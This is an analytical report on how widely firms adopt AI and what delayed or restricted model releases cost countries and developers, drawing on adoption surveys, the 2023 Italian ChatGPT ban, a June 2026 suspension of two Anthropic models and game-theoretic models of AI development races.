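*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined AI use and productivity at tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI had lower productivity at first, by 1.33 per cent for each standard deviation on an index of AI use. Among businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, the estimated loss was about 44 per cent, though the researchers do not think this loss is typical of firms well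 prepared for AI. The early adopters that survived then grew faster. At younger plants, for example, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 per cent higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

These losses were at least partly real, not just a statistical error. Inventories of half-finished goods built up, and firms bought robots and let workers go. Older plants also dropped management routines that had served them well, which explains about half of their loss. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran said in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*. The performance data end in 2022, so they cover machine vision and forecasting software more than chatbots, and the researchers could not tell when the average adopter came out ahead. Still, this is the best direct evidence that AI follows the pattern of electricity, at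 least in factories.

### How many American firms and workers use AI

The main official source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to AI use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could now say yes, and the rate jumped to about 18 per cent.

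Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share on the new question reached 24.6 per cent between 21 September and 4 October 2026. Comparing that figure with the 3.7 per cent of 2023 exaggerates the growth because the question changed, but both versions show a steady rise. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the October data by firm size and shows a rate of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees, against 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49.

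Other surveys give much higher numbers. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, but its data cover only businesses in the records of Ramp, a company that handles business payments. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census and Ramp figures with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of senior executives in four countries. For AI use by individuals, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites the Real-Time Population Survey, and Culbreth cites estimates by Microsoft.

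| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for an AI product during the month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
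| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | US individuals | Generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | US working-age population | Generative AI | 31.3% |

Much of the gap comes from who is in the sample. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank with 50,000, and most businesses are small. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18 to 32 per cent. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's measure misses firms that use only free tools and includes firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. Employees can use a chatbot without their employer's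 knowledge, which may be one reason the share of workers using AI was so far above the share of firms in late 2025.

The employment-weighted Census figure is probably the best of these measures of how widely AI is deployed, but it counts a firm in full even if only one department used AI once in a fortnight. The few measures of depth are much lower. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

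### China and Europe

The closest European match to the Census series is the yearly survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. It found that 20 per cent of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. A firm counts if it uses at least one technology from a list that includes speech recognition and machine learning. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, which raises its rate relative to the American one. The United States was therefore probably ahead of the EU as a whole, but it is hard to say by how much.

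In August 2025 China's State Council published the AI Plus plan, which aims to spread AI through research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Its targets are for AI-equipped devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. People replacing their old phones could help to meet such a target, even without changes in how factories and hospitals work.

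User numbers give only a rough idea of progress. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Microsoft's estimate for the United States was 31.3 per cent of working-age people, which ranked the country 21st out of 147, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 70.1 per cent. The Chinese and American figures come from different methods and dates, so they do not establish which country leads. Both also leave out AI that people use without thinking of it as AI. For example, Culbreth describes Chinese shops where customers pay by smiling at a camera, and a system in Hangzhou that reportedly raised traffic speeds by 15 per cent.

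### What holds adoption back

Reorganisation is the barrier with the most evidence behind it, from electrified factories to the manufacturing plants that McElheran and colleagues followed. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that AI is a "normal technology", says reorganisation is slow partly because much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Each firm therefore has to work out for itself where AI fits, and its lessons are hard to pass on to other firms.

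A lack of skills and data also slows adoption. The large losses at plants whose adoption depended on having AI expertise suggest that firms on the margin struggle most. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found, in a survey of about 28,500 plants, that 22.8 per cent used any AI in 2021. Those that did tended to have cloud computing and predictive software already, whereas older in-house computer systems made little difference. A firm that keeps its records on paper has several years of other work to do first. The paper also cites cost and a lack of applicable uses, as some firms have looked at AI and found nothing to use it for.

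Reliability matters most where errors do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. It had learned to use, among other signals, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt such tools slowly, and the essay expects regulators to keep adoption slow.

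The newest figures partly conflict with the essay's prediction. In early autumn 2026, 27.6 per cent of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three percentage points above the national rate. Much of that use could be for paperwork, which does not need a medical regulator's approval. So regulation may hold back the riskiest uses of AI in a sector without keeping AI out of it.

These explanations have little to do with access to the newest model. About three quarters of American businesses reported not using AI in the previous two weeks, although several developers had been selling capable models for years. Releasing the next model three months sooner would do little for most of them. It could help a firm that tried an earlier model and found it too unreliable or expensive, if the new one fixes the problem. Firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI would notice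 a delay first, because they can often switch to a better model without reorganising again.

### Faster than the personal computer, or slower

AI is probably spreading faster than earlier technologies. Most firms in rich countries already have the computers and internet connections it needs, and an employee can open an account in minutes. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. The long decline in arrival lags is further evidence of faster spread.

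The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that this comparison ignores how much people used each technology. A personal computer was a large purchase in 1984, so buyers probably meant to use it, while trying a chatbot is free. The same 2024 survey implied that generative AI assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours, and the essay suggests that adoption might be slower than for PCs if measured by hours of use.

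Both sides can be right because they are measuring different things. AI has arrived unusually fast, but intensive use has lagged behind, as it did with the internet in much of the world. The evidence on intensity is the most likely to go out of date, since the figure for working hours is more than two years old and models have improved a great deal since. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system that could learn a firm's procedures and connect itself to the firm's records would do part of the reorganising itself. Surveys that record only whether a firm uses AI would barely register such a change. The Census Bureau's 2026 supplement, which also covered business functions and workers' tasks, is more likely to detect it.

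## What a late or restricted release costs a country

If AI takes about 15 years to spread, a country loses little by releasing a model two months late compared with what it could gain by helping firms adopt AI faster. The loss is more noticeable if AI spreads within a few years, and it could last if users move to a foreign model during the delay and stay there. People who suddenly lost access to AI in Italy in 2023, and around the world in June 2026, complained of disruption, but there is little sign so far that many of them left for good.

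### Moving the adoption curve by two months

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms come round. A logistic curve describes this pattern. Let A(t) be the share of AI's eventual benefit that a country enjoys in year t:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the year adoption reaches half its final level, and k is the approximate yearly growth rate of adoption while few firms use AI. Growth slows as fewer firms remain to adopt it. The model assumes that benefits rise in proportion to adoption.

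Suppose a late release shifts the whole adoption curve d years to the right. The country then reaches each level of adoption d years later, but its final level is the same.

In total, the country loses d years of full benefit. The old and new curves are d years apart at every height between zero and one, so the area between them is d × 1. This holds for any curve that rises from zero to the same ceiling, logistic or not. If AI in full use would add $600 billion a year to an economy, a two-month delay would cost $100 billion. That figure leaves out discounting, which means counting later income for less. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the two-month delay reduces the present value of all the benefits by about 0.8 per cent.

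Moving the curve by d years creates a shortfall of at most about k × d / 4 at any one date, because the curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is k × ½ × ½, or k/4.

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that AI adoption follows a logistic curve and takes 15 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. That rise takes about 4.4/k years, where k is the annual growth rate, so k is 0.29. A two-month delay then lowers adoption by at most 1.2 percentage points. The gap is largest at the midpoint, when 48.8 per cent of the economy would be using AI instead of 50 per cent.

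If a country starting at 5 per cent shortened the 15 years to 12, perhaps by training more technicians, it would reach about 50 per cent in year eight instead of about 35. Over the whole period it would gain about two years of full benefit, roughly twelve times what it would lose from the two-month delay. Ding's proposals for community colleges and field services are meant to make the curve steeper, whereas an earlier release date only shifts it to an earlier start.

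The comparison changes if adoption takes only 4 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. In that case k is 1.1, and the same two-month delay lowers adoption by up to 4.6 percentage points. The total loss is still two months of full benefit, but it falls within a few years, when a rival might be able to exploit it. The light use that most firms reported in 2026 fits the slow curve better. The fast curve would become more plausible if AI systems began to do much of the work of reorganising firms.

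### How much of the delay reaches users

These figures assume that releasing a model two months late delays adoption by two months. The pass-through share is the part of a release delay that becomes an adoption delay:

adoption delay = pass-through share × release delay

An insurer may need a year to digitise its claims files and train its staff before AI is of much use to it. It can do that work with last year's model and switch to the new one when it arrives, so it loses little or nothing from a two-month delay, and its pass-through share is close to zero. A software company waiting for a more reliable model loses the full two months. A country's share is an average over many such firms, and it should give more weight to those with the most to gain.

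The table gives the largest shortfall from a two-month release delay under different assumptions.

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Pass-through share of 1 | Pass-through share of ¼ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 4 years | 4.6 points | 1.1 points |

In the autumn of 2026, most firms were not yet using the models already on sale, so the national share is probably well below one. But the share does not capture the loss to firms that already use AI, which have to work with a weaker model for two months. Their loss depends on how much better the new model is.

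For some buyers the share could be above one. A company that chooses its suppliers once a year may miss the date because of a two-month delay, then wait another ten months. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026), in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, point out that governments and firms in emerging markets plan digital infrastructure over several years and avoid suppliers whose access rules are unstable. A buyer can plan around a testing period of known length, but not around a model being withdrawn without warning.

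Capability gating instead lowers the curve's ceiling for as long as the gate stays in place. If a blocked ability accounts for 1 per cent of AI's full benefit, the loss exceeds that from a two-month delay after about 17 years of full adoption. A small restriction that nobody reviews can therefore lose a country more of AI's benefit than a more noticeable delay.

### Holding back every model

If a developer tests every model for two months before release, users get each one two months later than they otherwise would, but the delay does not accumulate. For example, if the developer finishes models in months 6, 12 and 18, they reach users in months 8, 14 and 20.

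The lag stays constant only if the developer trains the next model while it tests the current one. If it waited for each release before starting another six months of work, its models would come out in months 8, 16 and 24, and the tenth would be 20 months late. The lag would also grow if late releases cut the developer's revenue so much that it could not pay for the next round of training.

Premise 3 of the argument for early release is that rivals gain from the delay. If every release is delayed by two months, a rival whose firms get equally good models without waiting stays two months ahead, rather than gaining another two months with each release. The gap in ability could still widen if models improve faster each year, because they would then improve more in two months.

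All of this assumes that a delay changes only when people start, not what they do once they have access. The best evidence on this comes from people who had access and lost it.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in the country. It restored access on 28 April. Models were far weaker then and fewer people depended on them, so the episode cannot show how large a similar loss would be now. It is still useful because the ban was sudden and neighbouring countries kept their access, which gave economists a comparison group.

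Kreitmeir and Raschky have replaced their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, and its estimate that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 per cent should no longer be used. They had followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and estimated that the fall occurred in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, before output recovered.

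*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the output of over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain on the four working days before and after Italy banned ChatGPT. It found no significant change in overall output. About 23 per cent of less experienced users produced something on a typical day, and the ban raised that share by about two percentage points in Italy, possibly because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down. Experienced users in Italy closed fewer of the problem reports on their projects after the ban.

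Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, looked at a longer period and found a loss. They tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four afterwards. They measured output by counting new projects, changes to code and proposals for changes. During the ban, output fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy relative to the other two countries, then returned to its earlier level afterwards. Italians also took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages, although that estimate is less certain. Novices' output fell by 15.2 per cent and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned, while more experienced users showed no significant change.

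The two teams disagree even about whether beginners gained or lost. The length of the period each team studied cannot fully explain their different results, because Bonabi and colleagues estimated the largest weekly drop, about 8 per cent, in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall change. Their measures also differed, since Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day and Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. The ban seems to have reduced Italian programmers' output by several per cent at most while it lasted, and perhaps by no measurable amount.

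Many Italians got round the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped within days, as did the use of Tor, a network that does the same. Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of these workarounds by looking only at the first week, when they expected few people to have one. Their results barely changed, but the check is weak because the jump came so early. If many people kept using ChatGPT in secret, losing it did more harm than either team measured.

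Accounts also differ on which substitutes were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were accessible during the ban, whereas Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code, still worked. Bonabi and colleagues estimated a loss of 5.2 per cent on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5 per cent on projects in other languages. The difference is within the margin of error, but its direction is what one would expect if Copilot partly replaced the banned chatbot.

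Investors reacted more strongly than programmers. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology did around 9 per cent worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. Nobody knew that the ban would last only four weeks, so share prices may have reflected fears of a much longer one. A later journal article by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, reported that financial analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

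A late release should usually do less harm than the Italian ban did. The Italians lost a tool they were already using and had few others to turn to, while a firm waiting for a new model can keep using the old one. But many firms now depend on AI far more than anyone did in 2023. Output recovered after April 2023, which suggests that the effect of a delay is temporary, with the novices as a partial exception.

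### The suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The June 2026 suspension is more recent and involved far more capable models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June and disabled it worldwide on 12 June (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). It did so after the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 because it worried that users could get round the safeguards.

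Fable's customers had therefore had access to the model for three days, and few of them can have rebuilt their work around it. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would remain available. For an ordinary business, the suspension was more like a release delay of under three weeks than the Italian ban. A firm that could do its work with an older Claude model would have had a low pass-through share.

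Security teams lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and that many companies were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the government that its order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the restriction shortened the limited time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. She also warned that a ban on foreign nationals splits the teams of companies that employ engineers from many countries.

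These are credible accounts of what customers valued, but they come from people who wanted the order lifted, and they don't estimate how many flaws went unrepaired. Some defenders also regained access to Mythos after two weeks, when the government let Anthropic provide it to certain federal agencies and companies while Fable was still unavailable (Kitson, 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*). The government relaxed the remaining controls at the end of June (Fortune, 2026).

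Anthropic had to ration Fable when it came back in July, which suggests that the company had not permanently lost many customers. According to *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (Sood, 2026), the company blamed unexpectedly high demand for the phased relaunch and extended a period of free access several times as more people rushed to try the model. But new users could have hidden the departure of old ones, and free access attracts people who would not pay.

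Revenue is a somewhat better test. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the previous quarter. The third quarter began on the day Fable returned, so any lasting loss of customers should have shown up in it. Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards and attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several models, problems with Fable's data retention and a strong rival model from OpenAI. He does not list the suspension among the causes. Foreign customers in particular may still have become more hesitant, which a single total might not show.

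Anthropic told prospective investors that similar orders could follow and cause it "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies that sell shares have to disclose possible risks, so the warning is little evidence of actual harm.

### Whether users who leave come back

The argument that the cost is large depends on lost users not returning. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned after the June restrictions that limits on the release of American models could shift foreign sales to Chinese rivals. Muhaj and Kennedy describe how such a loss could become permanent. Once an alternative is widely used, developers build their software for it, and data standards and purchasing habits adjust to it. Switching back then becomes expensive, even if the original supplier has the better model.

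On the adoption curve, a permanent loss of users eventually outweighs a temporary delay. If a two-month delay drove away 5 per cent of users for good, the developer's loss from their absence would exceed its loss from the delay after about 40 months of full adoption, and would keep growing. Strong lock-in would therefore be the most important factor in the calculation.

However, much of that loss would not reduce the breadth of deployment. A factory in Ohio that replaces an American model with a Chinese one is still using AI. The American developer loses a customer and the United States may lose influence over standards, but the factory gets most of the benefit that Ding's theory is about. Switching also lowers the pass-through share, because the factory does not have to wait. An opponent of cautious release can count a firm as sitting idle during a delay or as switching to a foreign model,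 but not as both. Switching matters more under the leading-sector theory, in which a country's advantage comes from its AI companies.

Events in June 2026 gave the worry some support. The Beijing company Zhipu launched GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, one day after Anthropic disabled Fable, and Zhipu's founder drew attention to the contrast. The company's shares rose, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute took as a sign that the market "immediately understood the opening". Shen reported that developers and businesses around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. An article in Fortune (2026) during the suspension raised the possibility that foreign customers would drift towards home-grown models, but noted that Europe had no real alternative of its own. This evidence shows that people expected or were considering a shift, but it doesn't measure how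 many customers switched.

Some American companies have switched to Chinese models, mostly to save money. Kitson, citing CNBC, reports that the AI start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek to cut its costs drastically, and that Coinbase and Shopify have deployed Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and GLM-5.2. Releasing an expensive American model two months sooner would not have kept customers who left because of the price. Lindy's move is also evidence against strong lock-in, because a company that can transfer all its traffic to a new supplier can probably transfer it back for a better offer.

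Arbel and Tokson expect this kind of switching to stay common. They write that users increasingly treat models as interchangeable and that the leading laboratories change places on the rankings every month. They cite an internal memo by a senior Google engineer, who argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors. They concede that there are strong arguments on both sides, since developers might yet keep customers through lower prices, faster answers or more autonomous systems. For now, though, the Italian programmers who looked for ways back to ChatGPT and the rush to try Fable in July both suggest that a popular product keeps its appeal after a few weeks' absence.

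Lock-in is most plausible where buyers invest for many years. A ministry that builds a tax or health system around one model must train staff, adapt records and write long contracts. Muhaj and Kennedy add that suppliers gain an advantage when they bundle the technology with finance. But they also describe the most advanced models as a premium product that most such customers do not need. These customers want affordable systems that work in local languages and run on limited infrastructure. Testing the most capable model for two more months would hardly affect them, but if a model they relied on were suddenly withdrawn, they would have a good reason to choose one they can download and keep. A government that fears losing these markets therefore has more to gain from cheaper models and stable access terms than from shorter tests.

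## How the incentive to release early changes when the prize is adoption

According to the argument from deployment breadth, states and firms have reason to release AI models sooner and restrict them less. The strength of that reason depends on how much they would lose by waiting. In a winner-takes-all race, a month's delay can lose the whole prize. If the benefits come from years of use, the same delay loses about a month of benefits, unless users who start with a rival stay there. A country may be in this second situation while its firms and officials are in one much closer to a winner-takes-all race.

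### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

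A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Everyone gets 0 after a disaster. A rival's safe win is therefore as bad for the team as a disaster when e = 1, and as good as its own safe win when e = 0.

Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one of the n teams considers cutting its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when

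s × e / μ = 1/n, or s = μ / (e × n)

with safety limited to 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams the figure is 80 per cent.

This result depends on three assumptions. The loser gets little or nothing, a team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, and there is only one race, so the loser cannot recover with a later product. Benefits from adoption mainly change the first assumption. A country that did not build the leading AI can still use it or a slightly weaker one, so it still gets much of the value, which lowers e. With two teams, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 raises safety to its maximum and removes the risk.

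Lower enmity helps less when the teams know how they compare. Suppose the leading team is ahead by a capability gap of Δ and takes precautions s. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The leader is secure when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, so a leader with a close rival takes few precautions. With two teams and μ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster risk of 67 per cent at e = 1, and still 42 per cent at e = 0.5. AI developers can try each other's products and read the same rankings, so they are closer to this case than to complete ignorance.

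People may also take more risks than the payoffs justify. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on 341 participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. The unsafe option was faster and paid better. Participants chose it often even in the version with the highest private risk, and falling behind made them more likely to choose it. The experiment rewarded speed, so it does not show how participants would behave if most of the reward came from adoption.

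### What a month of testing costs

The numbers in this comparison are illustrative. A developer is deciding whether to test a new model for another month. In a race for a single prize worth 100, the extra month cuts its chance of winning by ten percentage points, for an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10.

If the same 100 comes instead from twenty years of full use, at 5 a year, a month's delay loses at most one month of full benefit, which is 5/12, or about 0.42. The loss from a month of testing is therefore at least 24 times as large in the race.

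Much of the difference comes from assuming that the month reduces the chance of winning by ten points. If it reduced the chance by only one point, the loss in the race would be 1, only a little more than 0.42. A ten-point reduction is plausible only when rivals are very close and a single finish settles the contest.

Lock-in makes the adoption case more like the race. If some users switch to a rival during the month and never return, the developer loses their payments for all twenty years. The users' country still gets most of the benefit of their AI use, so in the table it is assumed to lose only a tenth of the value of each user who switches.

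| Users lost for good | Cost to a developer whose sales are worth 100 | Cost to a country whose benefits are worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10.4 | 1.4 |

If the month's delay drives away about 9.6 per cent of users, the developer loses as much as it would in the race. There is little evidence that the interruptions of 2023 and 2026 caused permanent losses on that scale, so the upper rows are more realistic for a short, planned delay. But a developer cannot be sure of this in advance, and its loss rises much faster than the country's as more users leave.

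Wider use also increases expected harm. If an undiscovered fault harms every user a little each month, doubling the number of users doubles both the harm and the benefit of releasing early. The decision then depends on whether the fault harms the average user more each month than access benefits them, regardless of the number of users. In a race for a fixed prize, the number of users matters because the harm grows with it while the prize stays the same.

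Misuse can follow another pattern, because a single attacker may do enormous damage. Suppose one user in a million would carry out a serious attack with the model. The chance of at least one such attack is about 1 per cent with 10,000 users, nearly 10 per cent with 100,000 and 63 per cent with a million. A developer that starts with a small group therefore avoids most of this risk at first, and delays the country's wider use of the model by only a month or two.

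Wider deployment raises the stakes of both delaying a release and rushing it. Firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI lose more from a delay, but any fault missed for lack of testing also reaches them immediately.

### Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. That country receives A, which includes the benefits of developing and adopting AGI, while the other receives B, the benefits of adopting it later.

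If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, because a catastrophe would not stay within one country's borders. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and loses c.

The table shows what happens when A is 100, c is 10 and x is 0.3. These numbers are illustrative too.

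| Choices | If the second country gets B = 20 | If the second country gets B = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 60 each | 90 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 84 for the faster, 76 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 80 each |

When B is 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − x) × (A − B) is greater than c. When B is 80, a country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline has no reason to accelerate, because it would get 84 instead of 90. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it gets 80 by accelerating too and 76 by staying at the baseline, since the rival has already created the shared risk. This is a coordination game, because both countries staying at the baseline and both accelerating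 are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

Under Ding's theory, the coordination game is more likely. If adoption matters most and know-how leaks quickly, a country loses little by being second, so B is close to A. Each government can then show restraint, but only if it believes the other will too. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for countries to verify each other's commitments.

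In a longer version of the model, the countries choose again in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability p. Until it arrives, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. These are C for each country if both stay at the baseline, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

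With B at 80, the part about AGI, (0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c, comes to 4 − 10 = −6. If p is 0.5, restraint survives as long as accelerating alone earns less than 6 extra in each round. If p is 0.9, which means AGI is probably many rounds away, an extra 0.7 is enough to end restraint. In this model the catastrophe can happen only when AGI arrives, so when AGI is distant, countries are less restrained by fear of catastrophe and short-term earnings matter more. A country that expects decades of competition could care little about reaching AGI first and still be tempted to rush its products out if doing so earns more.

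Whether they do is an open question. Abraham and colleagues mention that haste could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress, but leave this out of the model. They also acknowledge that A and B combine the payoffs from development, diffusion and adoption, which countries could pursue separately. The model also has no firms. Governments choose the speed of AI development, not of the release of a finished AI system.

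### Firms that release early to beat each other

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), which is still marked as preliminary, deals directly with release. Two firms develop models that improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first gets and keeps a share α of the market, where α is more than half. Firms care about their discounted revenue and bear none of the harm that their models do to others.

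A firm without a rival would delay release until further improvement to its model no longer made up for the delay in income. A firm with a rival cannot wait that long, because each could gain by releasing just before the other. This pushes the release date earlier until a firm would gain as much from releasing a worse model first as from releasing a better one second.

In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market. In arbitrary units of time, competing firms release at 0.38, a monopolist that ignores all harm to others would release at 2.40, and the best date for society is 2.64. Competition therefore accounts for most of the gap between the firms' release date and the best one. If the first firm's share is 55 per cent, the same equation gives a release date of about 1.05. Weaker lock-in delays release considerably, but even a small advantage for the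 first firm makes release much earlier than it would be without a rival.

Adding more firms brings release forward further. Qi also considers staged release, where harm is proportional to the number of people who have the model. Firms can learn about risks from a small first group, but they shorten that stage as the advantage of being first to capture the market grows. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar choice, in which a laboratory weighs the protection from a period of defender-only access against the drawbacks of delaying general release.

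In Qi's model, a minimum quality standard can produce the best release date, because a firm gains nothing by finishing before its model is good enough. A charge equal to the expected harm moves release only from 0.38 to 0.78, because firms are still competing. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if firms have to freeze their models when it begins, because they then submit earlier versions to get a place in the queue. If they can keep improving their models while they wait, the delay raises quality.

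Two of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that a better AI system always does less harm. That is reasonable when the harm comes from unreliable answers, but Anthropic's Mythos became more dangerous as it got better at writing exploits, so more development time would not by itself have made it safer. The second is that one release divides the market permanently, whereas Arbel and Tokson expect users to keep switching. The model describes well how firms would act if lock-in were strong, or if they believed it was.

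AI developers seem to feel pressure to release early. Qi points out that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all released leading models in November 2025. In December, after Google's model overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" and moved staff and money from planned products to speed up the company's response. The November releases are weaker evidence than the "Code Red", because developers with similar chips and methods may finish their models at similar times anyway.

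### The state, the firm and the official

A state that accepts Ding's theory wants AI to be useful in as many parts of the economy as possible. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the damage from unsafe adoption falls mainly on the country that allows it, so there is no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to adopt AI carelessly. They compare AI with nuclear technology. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, where the danger was local. Fear of accidents led to a backlash that slowed nuclear power in many countries.

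This reasoning covers accidents in ordinary uses such as medicine and transport. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. A state that releases a model with strong hacking abilities passes part of the risk on to other countries, so it has less reason to be careful.

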